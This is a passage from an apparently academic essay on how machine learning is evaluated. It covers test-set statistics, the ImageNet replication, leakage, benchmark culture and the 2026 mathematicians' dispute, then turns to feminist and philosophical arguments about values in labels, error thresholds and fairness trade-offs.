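If the researchers test *k* models, the chance that at least one measurement is off by more than ε is at most *k* times as large. Set that total equal to a small probability *δ* and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, all *k* measured error rates then lie within ε of the true ones. For 10,000 test cases and *δ* = 0.05, ε is about 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. Because ε grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*, researchers can compare a very large number of models on one test set of moderate size.

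The guarantee holds for any predictor, whether it is a regression, a neural network whose workings nobody understands, or a fortune teller. It requires only that the test cases are independent draws and that the predictions don't depend on their labels. People who disagree completely about why pupils drop out can still agree on how often a given model was wrong. This is valuable to someone who distrusts theory, though it is the most a test can offer them.

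### Reusing the test set

In practice, researchers rarely settle on a model before testing it. They try one, look at its score and adjust it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this breaks the guarantee because a model changed in response to a test score depends on the test data. A team's leaderboard position can then keep improving even if its model performs no better on new data.

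In an extreme case, 1,000 "models" guess at random on 10,000 test cases, each with two possible answers. About half of the models will score slightly above 50% by luck. If only these models vote on each case, the majority will be right on about 57% of the test cases but still only half of new cases. The measured accuracy is seven points too high, three times the margin that the formula gives for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

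*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the measurement error when *k* models are evaluated on the same *n* test examples, with and without adapting the models to earlier test results. For models chosen independently of the test data, the error is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). A simple strategy for reusing the test set can raise it to the order of √(*k* / *n*), which grows much faster with the number of models.

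One remedy is to keep the test set secret, and another is to add noise to the scores that competitors see. Machine learning researchers mostly did neither. They put their test sets on the internet and reused them for years. Statisticians had good reason to expect the resulting scores to become worthless.

### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known benchmark, models sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A neural network won the 2012 competition, which started the deep learning boom. By the end of the decade, researchers had tuned models against the same pictures for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much of the apparent progress was real.

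"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The new photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and were uploaded at around the same time. Paid workers on the same online labour market checked the labels with the same instructions. The paper then tested dozens of published models on 10,000 new pictures, and did the same with 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes.

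Every model did worse. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Accuracy on the original pictures | Accuracy on the new pictures | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
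| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy, and their results counted against two of them. The drop was too large to be chance, because with 10,000 pictures the 95% margin of error for a single model is at most about one percentage point. If overuse of the old test set had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest time to tune them to that set. But the newest models lost slightly less than older ones. On ImageNet, each point of improvement on the old pictures went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7.

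The remaining explanation was a difference between the pictures. When the team kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones. A seemingly minor decision about which pictures to keep had changed the measured accuracy by more than ten points.

Reusing the test set had done so little damage partly because the models tested on it were similar. Mania and colleagues found that models built for ImageNet make the same mistakes far more often than their accuracy alone would imply. A thousand similar models therefore have fewer chances to fit the test set's quirks than a thousand unrelated ones would. Researchers also tend to act only on a new record and ignore lower scores, which limits how much they learn about the test data.

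In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of the critics' objections, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce bias and rely on poorly rewarded labour. He still thinks benchmarks worked, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Models kept their ranking from one dataset to another, though their accuracies changed. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images deliberately made unlike ImageNet, the ranking was the same.

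This is strong evidence that benchmark progress on images was real, but it is less reassuring for people who use a model. A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, but a school that acts on a model's warnings needs to know how often they are wrong among its own pupils. That is an absolute measure, like the accuracy scores that fell by eleven points or more when the pictures changed slightly.

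### Construct validity

A stable ranking of models also doesn't establish what ability the ranking measures. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A high score shows that a model is good at sorting images into these particular categories, though people often described ImageNet as a test of whether machines could see.

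The problem is larger for language models, because their benchmarks often have names like "reasoning" or "safety". *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Many of the concepts the benchmarks were meant to measure had no agreed definition.

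The review also gives an example of how a convenient choice of questions can mislead. Some benchmarks borrow problems from mathematics competitions that ban calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them is therefore weak evidence of how it handles awkward numbers, although a reader might take it as a measure of general mathematical ability.

Hardt's evidence on rankings answers part of this. If the best model on ImageNet is also the best on many other image tasks, then ImageNet measures something more general than the ability to tell dog breeds apart, even if nobody can define it well. Psychologists defend some of their tests on similar grounds. But Hardt does not think this defence extends to language models. Their benchmarks usually combine many tasks into a single ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which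 of the strong ones comes first. Developers have also trained their models on different and often undisclosed material, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more questions like those in the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it.

Bean and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they recommend that researchers define the concept being measured, choose questions that represent it and report uncertainty. This is ordinary advice in the measurement sciences, and a positivist could accept all of it. A benchmark with poor construct validity fails to meet the field's own standard of measurement, so such failures are a weaker argument against quantification than critics sometimes suppose.

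### Leakage

A held-out score can also be wrong because the data were not really held out. Leakage occurs when a model has information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Suppose a dropout dataset includes the date each pupil last returned a library book, and schools clear the accounts of pupils who leave. A model would learn that a cleared account predicts dropout. It would score very well on the test but be useless as an early warning, because schools clear the account only once the pupil has left.

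*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, surveyed reports of this problem and found it in 17 fields, where it affected 294 papers. Some cases were textbook errors, such as having no separate test set. Others were subtle, such as using a test set from a different population than the one the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about.

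Several papers had reported that complex machine learning models were clearly better at predicting civil wars than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage. In one analysis, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test records together, so the two sets were no longer independent. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

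Leakage is hard to notice because it produces good results. Researchers have less reason to look for a mistake when their model breaks a record than when it does badly. Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee in this case, because leakage violates its assumption of independence.

Donoho could reasonably cite the civil war study as support. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors because the earlier researchers had made their data and code available. The remedy Kapoor and Narayanan propose, a form on which researchers must justify the absence of each type of leakage, also stays within the field's own methods. But most of the 17 fields had borrowed machine learning, and they had adopted its models faster than the habits of checking that Donoho considers essential.

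### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sociologists have used a shared task to find out how predictable people's lives are. The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the contest they built on the study's data.

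The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables per family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, whether it suffered material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept the rest for the leaderboard and the final test.

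They scored the predictions by how much they improved on guessing the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here *yᵢ* is the true outcome for family *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average among the training families. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple regression with four variables chosen by a sociologist. The size of the errors also depended much more on the family than on the technique.

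This contest produced evidence of prediction's limits that is at least as persuasive as any critic's. An ethnographer can show that one family's life took an unexpected turn, but showing that nobody could have predicted most of the variation from thousands of survey answers requires a common dataset, a hidden test and many motivated competitors. The contest supports the practitioners' claim that their test can prove them wrong.

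Researchers disagree about what the low scores imply. Better predictions might only require data on more families or better questions. *Machine Demons* (Pardo-Guerra, 2026) quotes Salganik's view that failures should make researchers work harder to measure what they can and cannot predict. Pardo-Guerra, a sociologist, doubts that more data will be enough. He borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between kinds of thing that stay the same when people classify them, such as masses, and kinds that change, such as social classes and races. Census officials in Britain and the United States code ethnicity differently, and the categories may change how people see themselves. Adding more records to a model that treats such categories as fixed will not account for this.

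The contest cannot settle the matter, because the children were all from one country and one generation. The scores also did not show why the predictions had gone wrong, so Lundberg and colleagues, including some of the organisers, later interviewed 40 of the families at length to look for reasons. In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), they combined the interviews with a mathematical breakdown of prediction error and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

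Pardo-Guerra also objects that when a model predicts educational attainment from genetic markers, researchers often talk as though they had found a force and not just a regularity. He points out that Comte had a similar complaint about the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who found that the numbers of crimes and suicides hardly varied from year to year. Comte thought such regularities were not yet a science of society, because no theory connected them. Much of machine learning would fall short of positivism by this standard.

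### Fast progress and a monoculture

Bernard Koch and David Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) examines how a field changes when it organises itself around scores. They used interviews and computational analysis of publications to trace how AI research changed after the 1980s. Until then, funders had mostly left researchers to explore and to judge progress among themselves. When that approach failed to produce the promised results and funding ran out, the American government redirected the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

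Koch and Peterson think benchmarking succeeded. Benchmarks made clear what counted as a contribution, so newcomers could join quickly and funders could see what they were paying for. Koch and Peterson see this success as a challenge to the common belief that science needs open-ended exploration to advance. But benchmarking also gave researchers little reward for exploration, because new approaches seldom set records at first. The field therefore converged on ever larger deep learning models and neglected questions such as how to explain a model's output or reduce its energy use.

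*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), an earlier study by Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues, found a similar concentration in dataset use. More than half of the dataset uses in a large online index of machine learning papers involved datasets from twelve institutions.

Defenders can point out that benchmarks have also helped new methods replace dominant ones. Deep networks were a minority interest until one won the ImageNet contest in 2012. A few years later, a design called the transformer displaced the recurrent networks that had been standard for language. In both cases, researchers could show publicly that the new method was better without first persuading the leaders of the field.

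Donoho supplies evidence for both sides. He says that other designs could have matched the network that won in 2012 while being easier to explain and using less computing power. If someone had entered one, researchers might have spent the next decade building on it instead. Donoho takes this to show that the system of challenges mattered more than deep learning did. It also shows that the direction of research can depend on who happens to enter a single contest, which is close to what Koch and Peterson fear.

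The ImageNet findings support the same conclusion. Mania and colleagues attribute the similarity of models to shared assumptions, past experience and standard practices. That similarity helped protect the test set from overuse. If researchers had tried more varied approaches, as Koch and Peterson would like, the public test sets might have become unreliable sooner. Greater variety would probably require fresh test data more often, which is practical for photographs but not for a study that follows children for fifteen years.

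The narrowing of the field is well documented, but whether a more varied field would have made better progress is still mostly a matter of judgement, because no such field exists for comparison.

### Prediction spreads to other sciences

*From inference to prediction* tracks the spread of machine learning methods to other fields. It covers 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that mention at least one of 255 techniques in the title or abstract. In the 1990s, these made up less than 2% of publications in any broad area of science. Over the whole period, they made up 15% of publications in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine.

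The study classifies linear and logistic regression as tools of inference, which show how variables are related, and deep learning as a tool of prediction. Since about 2015, publications that mention deep learning have grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every area. Publications that mention regression have grown more slowly than average in the health and social sciences, where researchers have traditionally wanted interpretable models.

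The evidence for a change in standards of knowledge is less direct than it looks. Regression is so familiar that many researchers may no longer mention it in an abstract, and they can use it for prediction as well as inference. Logistic regression was still the technique named most often over the whole period, in 11% of the publications. The findings for the social sciences also depend on how the years are compared. Compared with the years up to 2015, regression's share of the techniques named there was about the same or slightly higher afterward, but the annual figures show a marked decline. Both results could be true if the share rose before 2015 and then fell.

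A second finding, which bears more directly on Donoho's argument, is that the fastest growth since 2022 has been in the use of large language models from companies. In the first wave, from 2015 to 2021, scientists mostly trained deep networks on their own data and could report what they had done. A scientist who uses a company's model often controls only the prompt, and cannot inspect the training data or prevent the company from changing the model, so other people may be unable to repeat the work. The sciences are adopting predictive methods while losing some of the openness that made those methods trustworthy.

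### Solving and understanding

In September 2026 the dispute over scores reached mathematics. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published a declaration, which the mathematician Terence Tao reproduced on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight (quoted in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, Cornelißen, 2026).

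*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business news service 第一财经, compares famous mathematical problems to landmarks. Solving one usually meant that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until it was fit for a textbook. A solved problem was a good sign of understanding as long as people could solve it only by understanding it. If a machine can produce the answer without anyone gaining the idea, the number of solved problems can rise without any increase in understanding.

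Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, regarding human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its "residue".

This view leaves out the machine-checked proofs of the same year, in which a program verifies every step of the argument. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced such a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents produced it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff, and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A machine-checked proof is better than any held-out test because it has no sampling error and does not depend on old and new cases being alike. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, which is a much milder form of the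 problem of construct validity. They now know that the theorem is true with more certainty than any one reader of the human proof could have reached.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, uses the same theorem to argue against the medallists. Its original proof was already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully, yet mathematicians accepted it. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, with symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proof. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce, as they have done with difficult human proofs.

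Nguyen's answer assumes that people will still do this work, but the medallists worry that they will have less time and less reason to. They say companies have announced some solutions so hastily that nobody had properly written them up, identified the new ideas or credited earlier work. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems whose answers are often of little use to anyone else. Teachers set these problems to find out whether students can solve them, which a proof checker can't establish by confirming that an answer is correct.

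## Objectivity and values in data, labels and metrics

A held-out test measures how well a model's predictions match the labels. Before running the test, people have to decide what to predict, how to label it, which errors to count and at what score to act. Feminist philosophers of science and STS scholars argue that the data do not settle such decisions, so researchers draw on theory and values to make them. They also argue that the norms of the field let researchers leave these decisions unstated, which makes results that depend on a particular point of view look neutral.

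Most of this argument is older than modern machine learning. Philosophers developed it while thinking about toxicology, hormones and the study of women's work, so applying it to machine learning requires separate evidence.

### What the data leave open

Data describe what somebody observed, while a hypothesis usually describes the process behind it. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, argues that researchers need background assumptions to get from one to the other. Suppose people exposed to a certain hormone tend to behave in a certain way. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if hormones regulate such behaviour and are not just a by-product of whatever does. Researchers seldom state such assumptions because everyone around them shares them. Longino thinks that social values can enter science through these assumptions even when researchers are honest.

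School records can also be interpreted in different ways. They might show, for example, that suspended pupils leave school early more often than others. Someone who assumes that schools suspend pupils for good reason will see this as evidence that unruly pupils drop out, while someone who assumes that schools suspend some pupils too readily will see it as evidence that schools push them out.

A purely predictive model avoids this dispute because it uses the correlation without explaining it, but it still needs assumptions. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other on average across every pattern the world might follow. Suppose a school records whether each pupil is frequently absent and whether they recently changed schools, which makes four types of pupil. The training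 data cover three of the types, and within each type either all pupils leave or all stay. Two rules then fit the data perfectly, one predicting that the fourth type will leave and the other that it will stay. An algorithm can choose between them only by using a preference that the data do not contain, such as a preference for simpler rules.

This proves that learning requires assumptions, but not that the assumptions are moral or political, since a preference for simple rules is neither. Showing that learning involves values takes a separate argument, and the best-known one concerns the consequences of being wrong.

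### The costs of error

The value-free ideal excludes moral and social values only from the internal stages of research, in which scientists choose methods and describe and interpret their data. According to Douglas in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the ideal's defenders accept that these values may guide what scientists study, how they treat human subjects and what people do with the results. They also accept that scientists prefer theories with "epistemic" virtues, which serve knowledge itself.

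The classic argument against the idea that science can be value-free is the philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner starts from the premise that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make this kind of decision when they choose a significance level. At the usual 5% level, researchers testing for an effect that does not exist will wrongly report finding it about one time in twenty. Rudner pointed out that no theory singles out 5% as the right level.

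His argument applies directly to a dropout warning. Suppose that failing to flag a pupil who leaves does an amount of harm *m*, and that flagging a pupil who would have stayed does an amount of harm *a*. If a pupil's chance of leaving is *q*, the expected harm is *qm* without a flag and (1 − *q*)*a* with one. Flagging the pupil does less expected harm when

q > a / (a + m)

Wisconsin's high-risk label began at about a 25% chance of not graduating on time. By this formula, that threshold is right if failing to flag a pupil who won't graduate on time is three times as bad as flagging one who will. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Because Wisconsin's scores understated pupils' chances of graduating on time, the ratio its threshold implied was higher than three. The department may never have reasoned this way, but any threshold implies some ratio between the harms.

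One could object that scientists need only report the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. This is the weakest part of his paper, because a researcher can report an estimate without treating it as settled. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

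Douglas's better reply is that scientists make uncertain judgements long before they have a probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling too few of the doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin seem safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored evaluation in the 1990s contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

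Douglas argues that scientists often cannot estimate the margin of error in each such judgement, which they would need to do to carry it through to the final result. For example, studies of disease in large populations rely on death certificates, and nobody knows well how unreliable these are for some rare cancers.

People who prepare training data have to decide how to label ambiguous cases. When a pupil disappears from a state's records, the pupil may have left school or moved to another state. Counting every such pupil as a dropout overstates the dropout rate at schools whose families move often, while excluding them all misses some real dropouts. The model then learns from the labels as if they were facts, and testing it on held-out data will not reveal the mistake, because those labels follow the same rule.

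Douglas limits her argument to science that people use to make decisions, especially in public policy, and sets aside research meant to develop new technologies. The argument covers a dropout warning but may not cover a mathematical paper about a faster training method, because it is often impossible to say who would suffer from an error in such a paper. It is therefore more relevant to applied machine learning than to theoretical work.

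### One model, two groups and three error rates

Arithmetic provides a proof, for at least one kind of choice, that data cannot settle it. Suppose that a school authority uses the same warning model for two groups of 300 pupils (the numbers are invented). In group A, 40% of the pupils leave early, and in group B 20% do. The model seems to treat the groups alike, because in both of them 60% of its flags are correct and it catches 70% of the pupils who leave. The counts show a large difference all the same:

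| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who leave early | 120 | 60 |
| Leavers with a flag | 84 | 42 |
| All flags | 140 | 70 |
| False alarms | 56 | 28 |
| Pupils who stay | 180 | 240 |
| Share of stayers with a false alarm | 31% | 12% |

Among pupils who will stay, those in group A are more than two and a half times as likely to get a false alarm as those in group B.

An identity that holds for every yes-or-no prediction explains the gap. Write *p* for the share of a group that leaves, *r* for the share of leavers the model catches and *v* for the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags then make up *pr* of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of pupils who stay, 1 − *p*, gives

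false-alarm rate = r × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

In the example *r* and *v* are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the last factor, which is 0.67 for group A and 0.25 for group B. As long as the groups leave at different rates, no model can make all three measures equal, unless its flags are never wrong or never right. The authority can equalise any two of them and must accept a gap in the third:

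| Equal in both groups | Unequal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags correct (60%) and leavers caught (70%) | Stayers with a false alarm | 31% | 12% |
| Flags correct (60%) and false alarms (12%) | Leavers caught | 26% | 70% |
| Leavers caught (70%) and false alarms (12%) | Flags correct | 80% | 60% |

The authority could reach the second row by cancelling five of every eight flags in group A at random. To reach the third row, it would need a model that is better at telling group A's leavers from its stayers.

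Which gap is worst depends on what happens to flagged pupils. If a flag brings free tutoring, a false alarm does little harm, and the pupils with reason to complain are the leavers the model missed. If a flag leads teachers to expect less of a pupil, false alarms do the harm, mostly to group A's stayers. A counsellor with time for only a few pupils may care most that a flag is equally reliable for everyone.

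Researchers could find out, for example, whether teachers expect less of flagged pupils. But someone still has to decide how to weigh harm to one pupil against harm to another, and more data about the model will not resolve that. The same is true of any model that makes mistakes about groups with different rates of the outcome, which includes many models that make predictions about people. It applies much less to a model that reads handwritten digits, where most people agree on which errors matter.

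### What influential papers mention

Values could affect research even if researchers stated them openly, so the claim that the field leaves them unstated needs evidence from what researchers write. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence. It examines the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded what each sentence presented as desirable.

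They found 59 values. Performance came first, in 96% of the papers, followed by generalization in 89%. Building on earlier work, quantitative evidence and efficiency each appeared in between 84% and 88%, and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The team also recorded whether each paper connected its project to a need in society:

| Connection to a societal need | Share of papers |
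|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68% |
| Mentioned without explanation | 17% |
| Explained to some extent | 11% |
| Explained rigorously | 4% |

Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it and one discussed it. Those 98 included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video.

Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement was substantial on societal needs (weighted kappa 0.60) and possible harms (0.79), but only moderate on which values each paper contained (0.45). A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The team deliberately chose papers that had shaped the field, so the sample is not random. It ends in 2019, before large language models came into wide use, so the figures are best read as a historical record.

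The results support the claim that influential authors could succeed without mentioning social purposes or harms, but they do not show that these authors had never thought about them. Conference papers are short, and a proof that an algorithm converges may have no particular intended use, but the omission is much harder to excuse in a paper on face-swapping.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that the common values serve those who are already powerful, but the evidence for this is more mixed. They have a good case about performance, which the papers usually measured as average accuracy, with every example counting equally. If a group makes up 5% of pupils and its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, so a researcher who watches the average may not notice.

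Birhane and colleagues' inference that efficiency favours organisations with the most computers is more open to dispute. They base it on their finding that, among papers that emphasised efficiency, only 15% emphasised needing few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to train larger models. But a method that halves the cost of training also helps a small laboratory, even if the paper introducing it doesn't mention this.

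*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study, much larger but less detailed. It searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words associated with ten values, including fairness and effects on society. It found that fields such as computer vision stress performance, generalizability and novelty, which agrees with the earlier study, while research on operating systems stresses efficiency and performance. Papers in interdisciplinary areas such as human–computer interaction are more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty. In AI-related fields, mentions of seven of the ten values increased over the decade.

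Jiang and colleagues do not report what share of abstracts mentions a societal need or a possible harm, so their study cannot show whether papers still leave these out as often as Birhane and colleagues found. Word lists can also miss values that authors express subtly. Birhane and colleagues found this problem when they tried automatic methods, which favoured values with obvious vocabulary.

### The theory-free ideal

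Researchers can leave their theories, as well as their values, unstated. Andrews uses the term "theory-free ideal" for the belief that science should reduce or even eliminate the role of prior ideas about the subject being studied. For example, a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as searching a large dataset for patterns without considering where the data came from. Andrews concedes that the average scientist would probably deny that machine learning will make theory unnecessary, but thinks the ideal still influences their work, partly because funders reward methods that sound revolutionary.

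AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers used a great deal of biology, though the system is often cited as a triumph of learning from data. They gave it sequences of related proteins from different species, because two parts of a protein that tend to change together in evolution probably touch when it folds. They also wrote chemistry into the training objective, penalising shapes that broke the known geometry of the bonds.

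The other case is a popular way of analysing which genes are active in single cells. The data may cover thousands of genes in millions of cells. Researchers compress them in two steps into a two-dimensional coloured plot and treat the clusters as cell types or stages of development. Supporters recommend the method because they consider it driven by data and free of human bias. In 2021, the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on an artificial shape whose structure they knew. The plot hid that structure and showed groups that did not exist. Chari and Pachter recommended deciding in advance which features of the data matter to the question and choosing a method that preserves them.

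Andrews concludes that machine learning succeeds in science when researchers work openly with theory and goes wrong when they suppress it. Two cases chosen for contrast, AlphaFold and plots of gene-activity data, cannot establish this, and they differ in another way that may matter as much. Biologists could check AlphaFold's predictions against protein shapes that other laboratories had measured, but nobody knows the right answer for most gene-activity data. A defender of held-out tests could say that the plots failed because there was no test, and that theory had little to do with it. Chari and Pachter discovered the failure by constructing a case in which they did know the answer.

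Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) describe physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, as a pseudoscience that machine learning has revived. A physiognomic model can pass a test without detecting character. Suppose a model learns to tell photographs of convicted criminals from photographs of other people, and does so accurately on pictures it has not seen. If the criminals' pictures all come from police files and the others from company websites, the model may have learned to recognise lighting and clothes. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes the same kind of error in medicine, where a network may classify a scan as cancer because of non-medical information in the image.

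Even if the photographs were perfectly matched, the label would record who was convicted, which depends on policing and the courts as well as on conduct. A researcher can infer criminal character from the test score only by assuming that character shows in the face. This assumption has long been used against despised groups, but a researcher who believes that data need no interpretation never has to state or defend it.

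### Objectivity from somewhere

Critics who hold that theory and values are unavoidable must explain what makes some research more objective than other research. Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, does so using examples from vision. *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) rejects the "god trick" of "seeing everything from nowhere". A dog's eyes, an insect's eyes and a satellite's camera each pick up some things and miss others. Even a space probe's picture of Jupiter, which can be accurate, reaches the public only after people have turned digital signals into colours. Haraway sums up her thesis of situated knowledge as "only partial perspective promises objective vision". She argues that every view comes from some position, and that people can hold its makers responsible only if they know what that position is.

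A state's school records describe pupils from an administrator's point of view. They include absences and suspensions, but they seldom give the reason for an absence, and they leave out complaints about unfair teachers. Even if the records are entirely correct and a model trained on them predicts well, it would be misleading to call the result a complete picture of why pupils are at risk.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) argues that repeating an experiment works well for exposing values that differ between researchers, because one team's bias stands out when another team gets a different result, but that it cannot expose values all the teams share. The 2019 replication of ImageNet had this limitation. It showed the effect of selecting different pictures but kept the original categories, so it could not have revealed any problem with having far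 more breeds of dog than kinds of person.

Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine themselves and their community as critically as they examine their subject. She recommends starting from the lives of people with little power, since they have less reason to take existing arrangements for granted. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees some men for abstract thought. Those men tend to see care as natural rather than as work. Researchers who start from women's lives will ask who does this work and why.

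Harding draws research questions from the lives of disadvantaged people, but does not claim that these people are always right. The answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of officials. Anyone can start from these lives. Marx and Engels started from the lives of factory workers, though they were not factory workers themselves. In the school example, researchers would begin with the pupils who left and ask what the school had done before they left. Harding's main evidence is that feminist research in biology and the social sciences has exposed many sexist errors that the usual methods had missed. This shows that such starting points can be fruitful, but not how often they work better than others.

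Longino puts less weight on where researchers start than on how they criticise each other. She proposes four conditions for effective criticism in a community: it must have recognised places for criticism, and its members must change their views in response, judge by public standards, and share intellectual authority with reasonable equality.

Machine learning meets some of these conditions unusually well. It has conferences, public code and clear standards, and researchers will consider an unknown student's work if it gets a better score. But this equality mostly applies to people who can express their criticism as a score. A teacher who objects that on-time graduation is the wrong thing to predict cannot prove it on a leaderboard that uses on-time graduation as the label. Longino also requires that critics be able to question the standards themselves. She warns that a community whose members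 all share an assumption may reinforce it by criticising everything else, and she recommends seeking criticism from outside the community.

### Questions and answers

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept much of this and still insist that values determine only which questions researchers ask. On this view, once a school authority has chosen its label and threshold, the share of stayers in group A who get a false alarm is 31%, regardless of the political views of whoever calculates it.

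This is correct, and it limits what the critics can conclude. Douglas agrees that evidence describes the world, while values express what people want or think right. In her account, values help decide how much evidence is enough, but they do not count as evidence. A researcher who reported a false-alarm rate of 12% for group A out of sympathy with its pupils would be wrong.

The objection is weaker when applied to the questions people usually want answered. A school buying a system to identify pupils who need help wants to know more than its false-alarm rate. Whether the system identifies those pupils depends on the label and on which mistakes the school can tolerate. Values also affect how researchers produce the answer, as they did when pathologists classified the doubtful slides.

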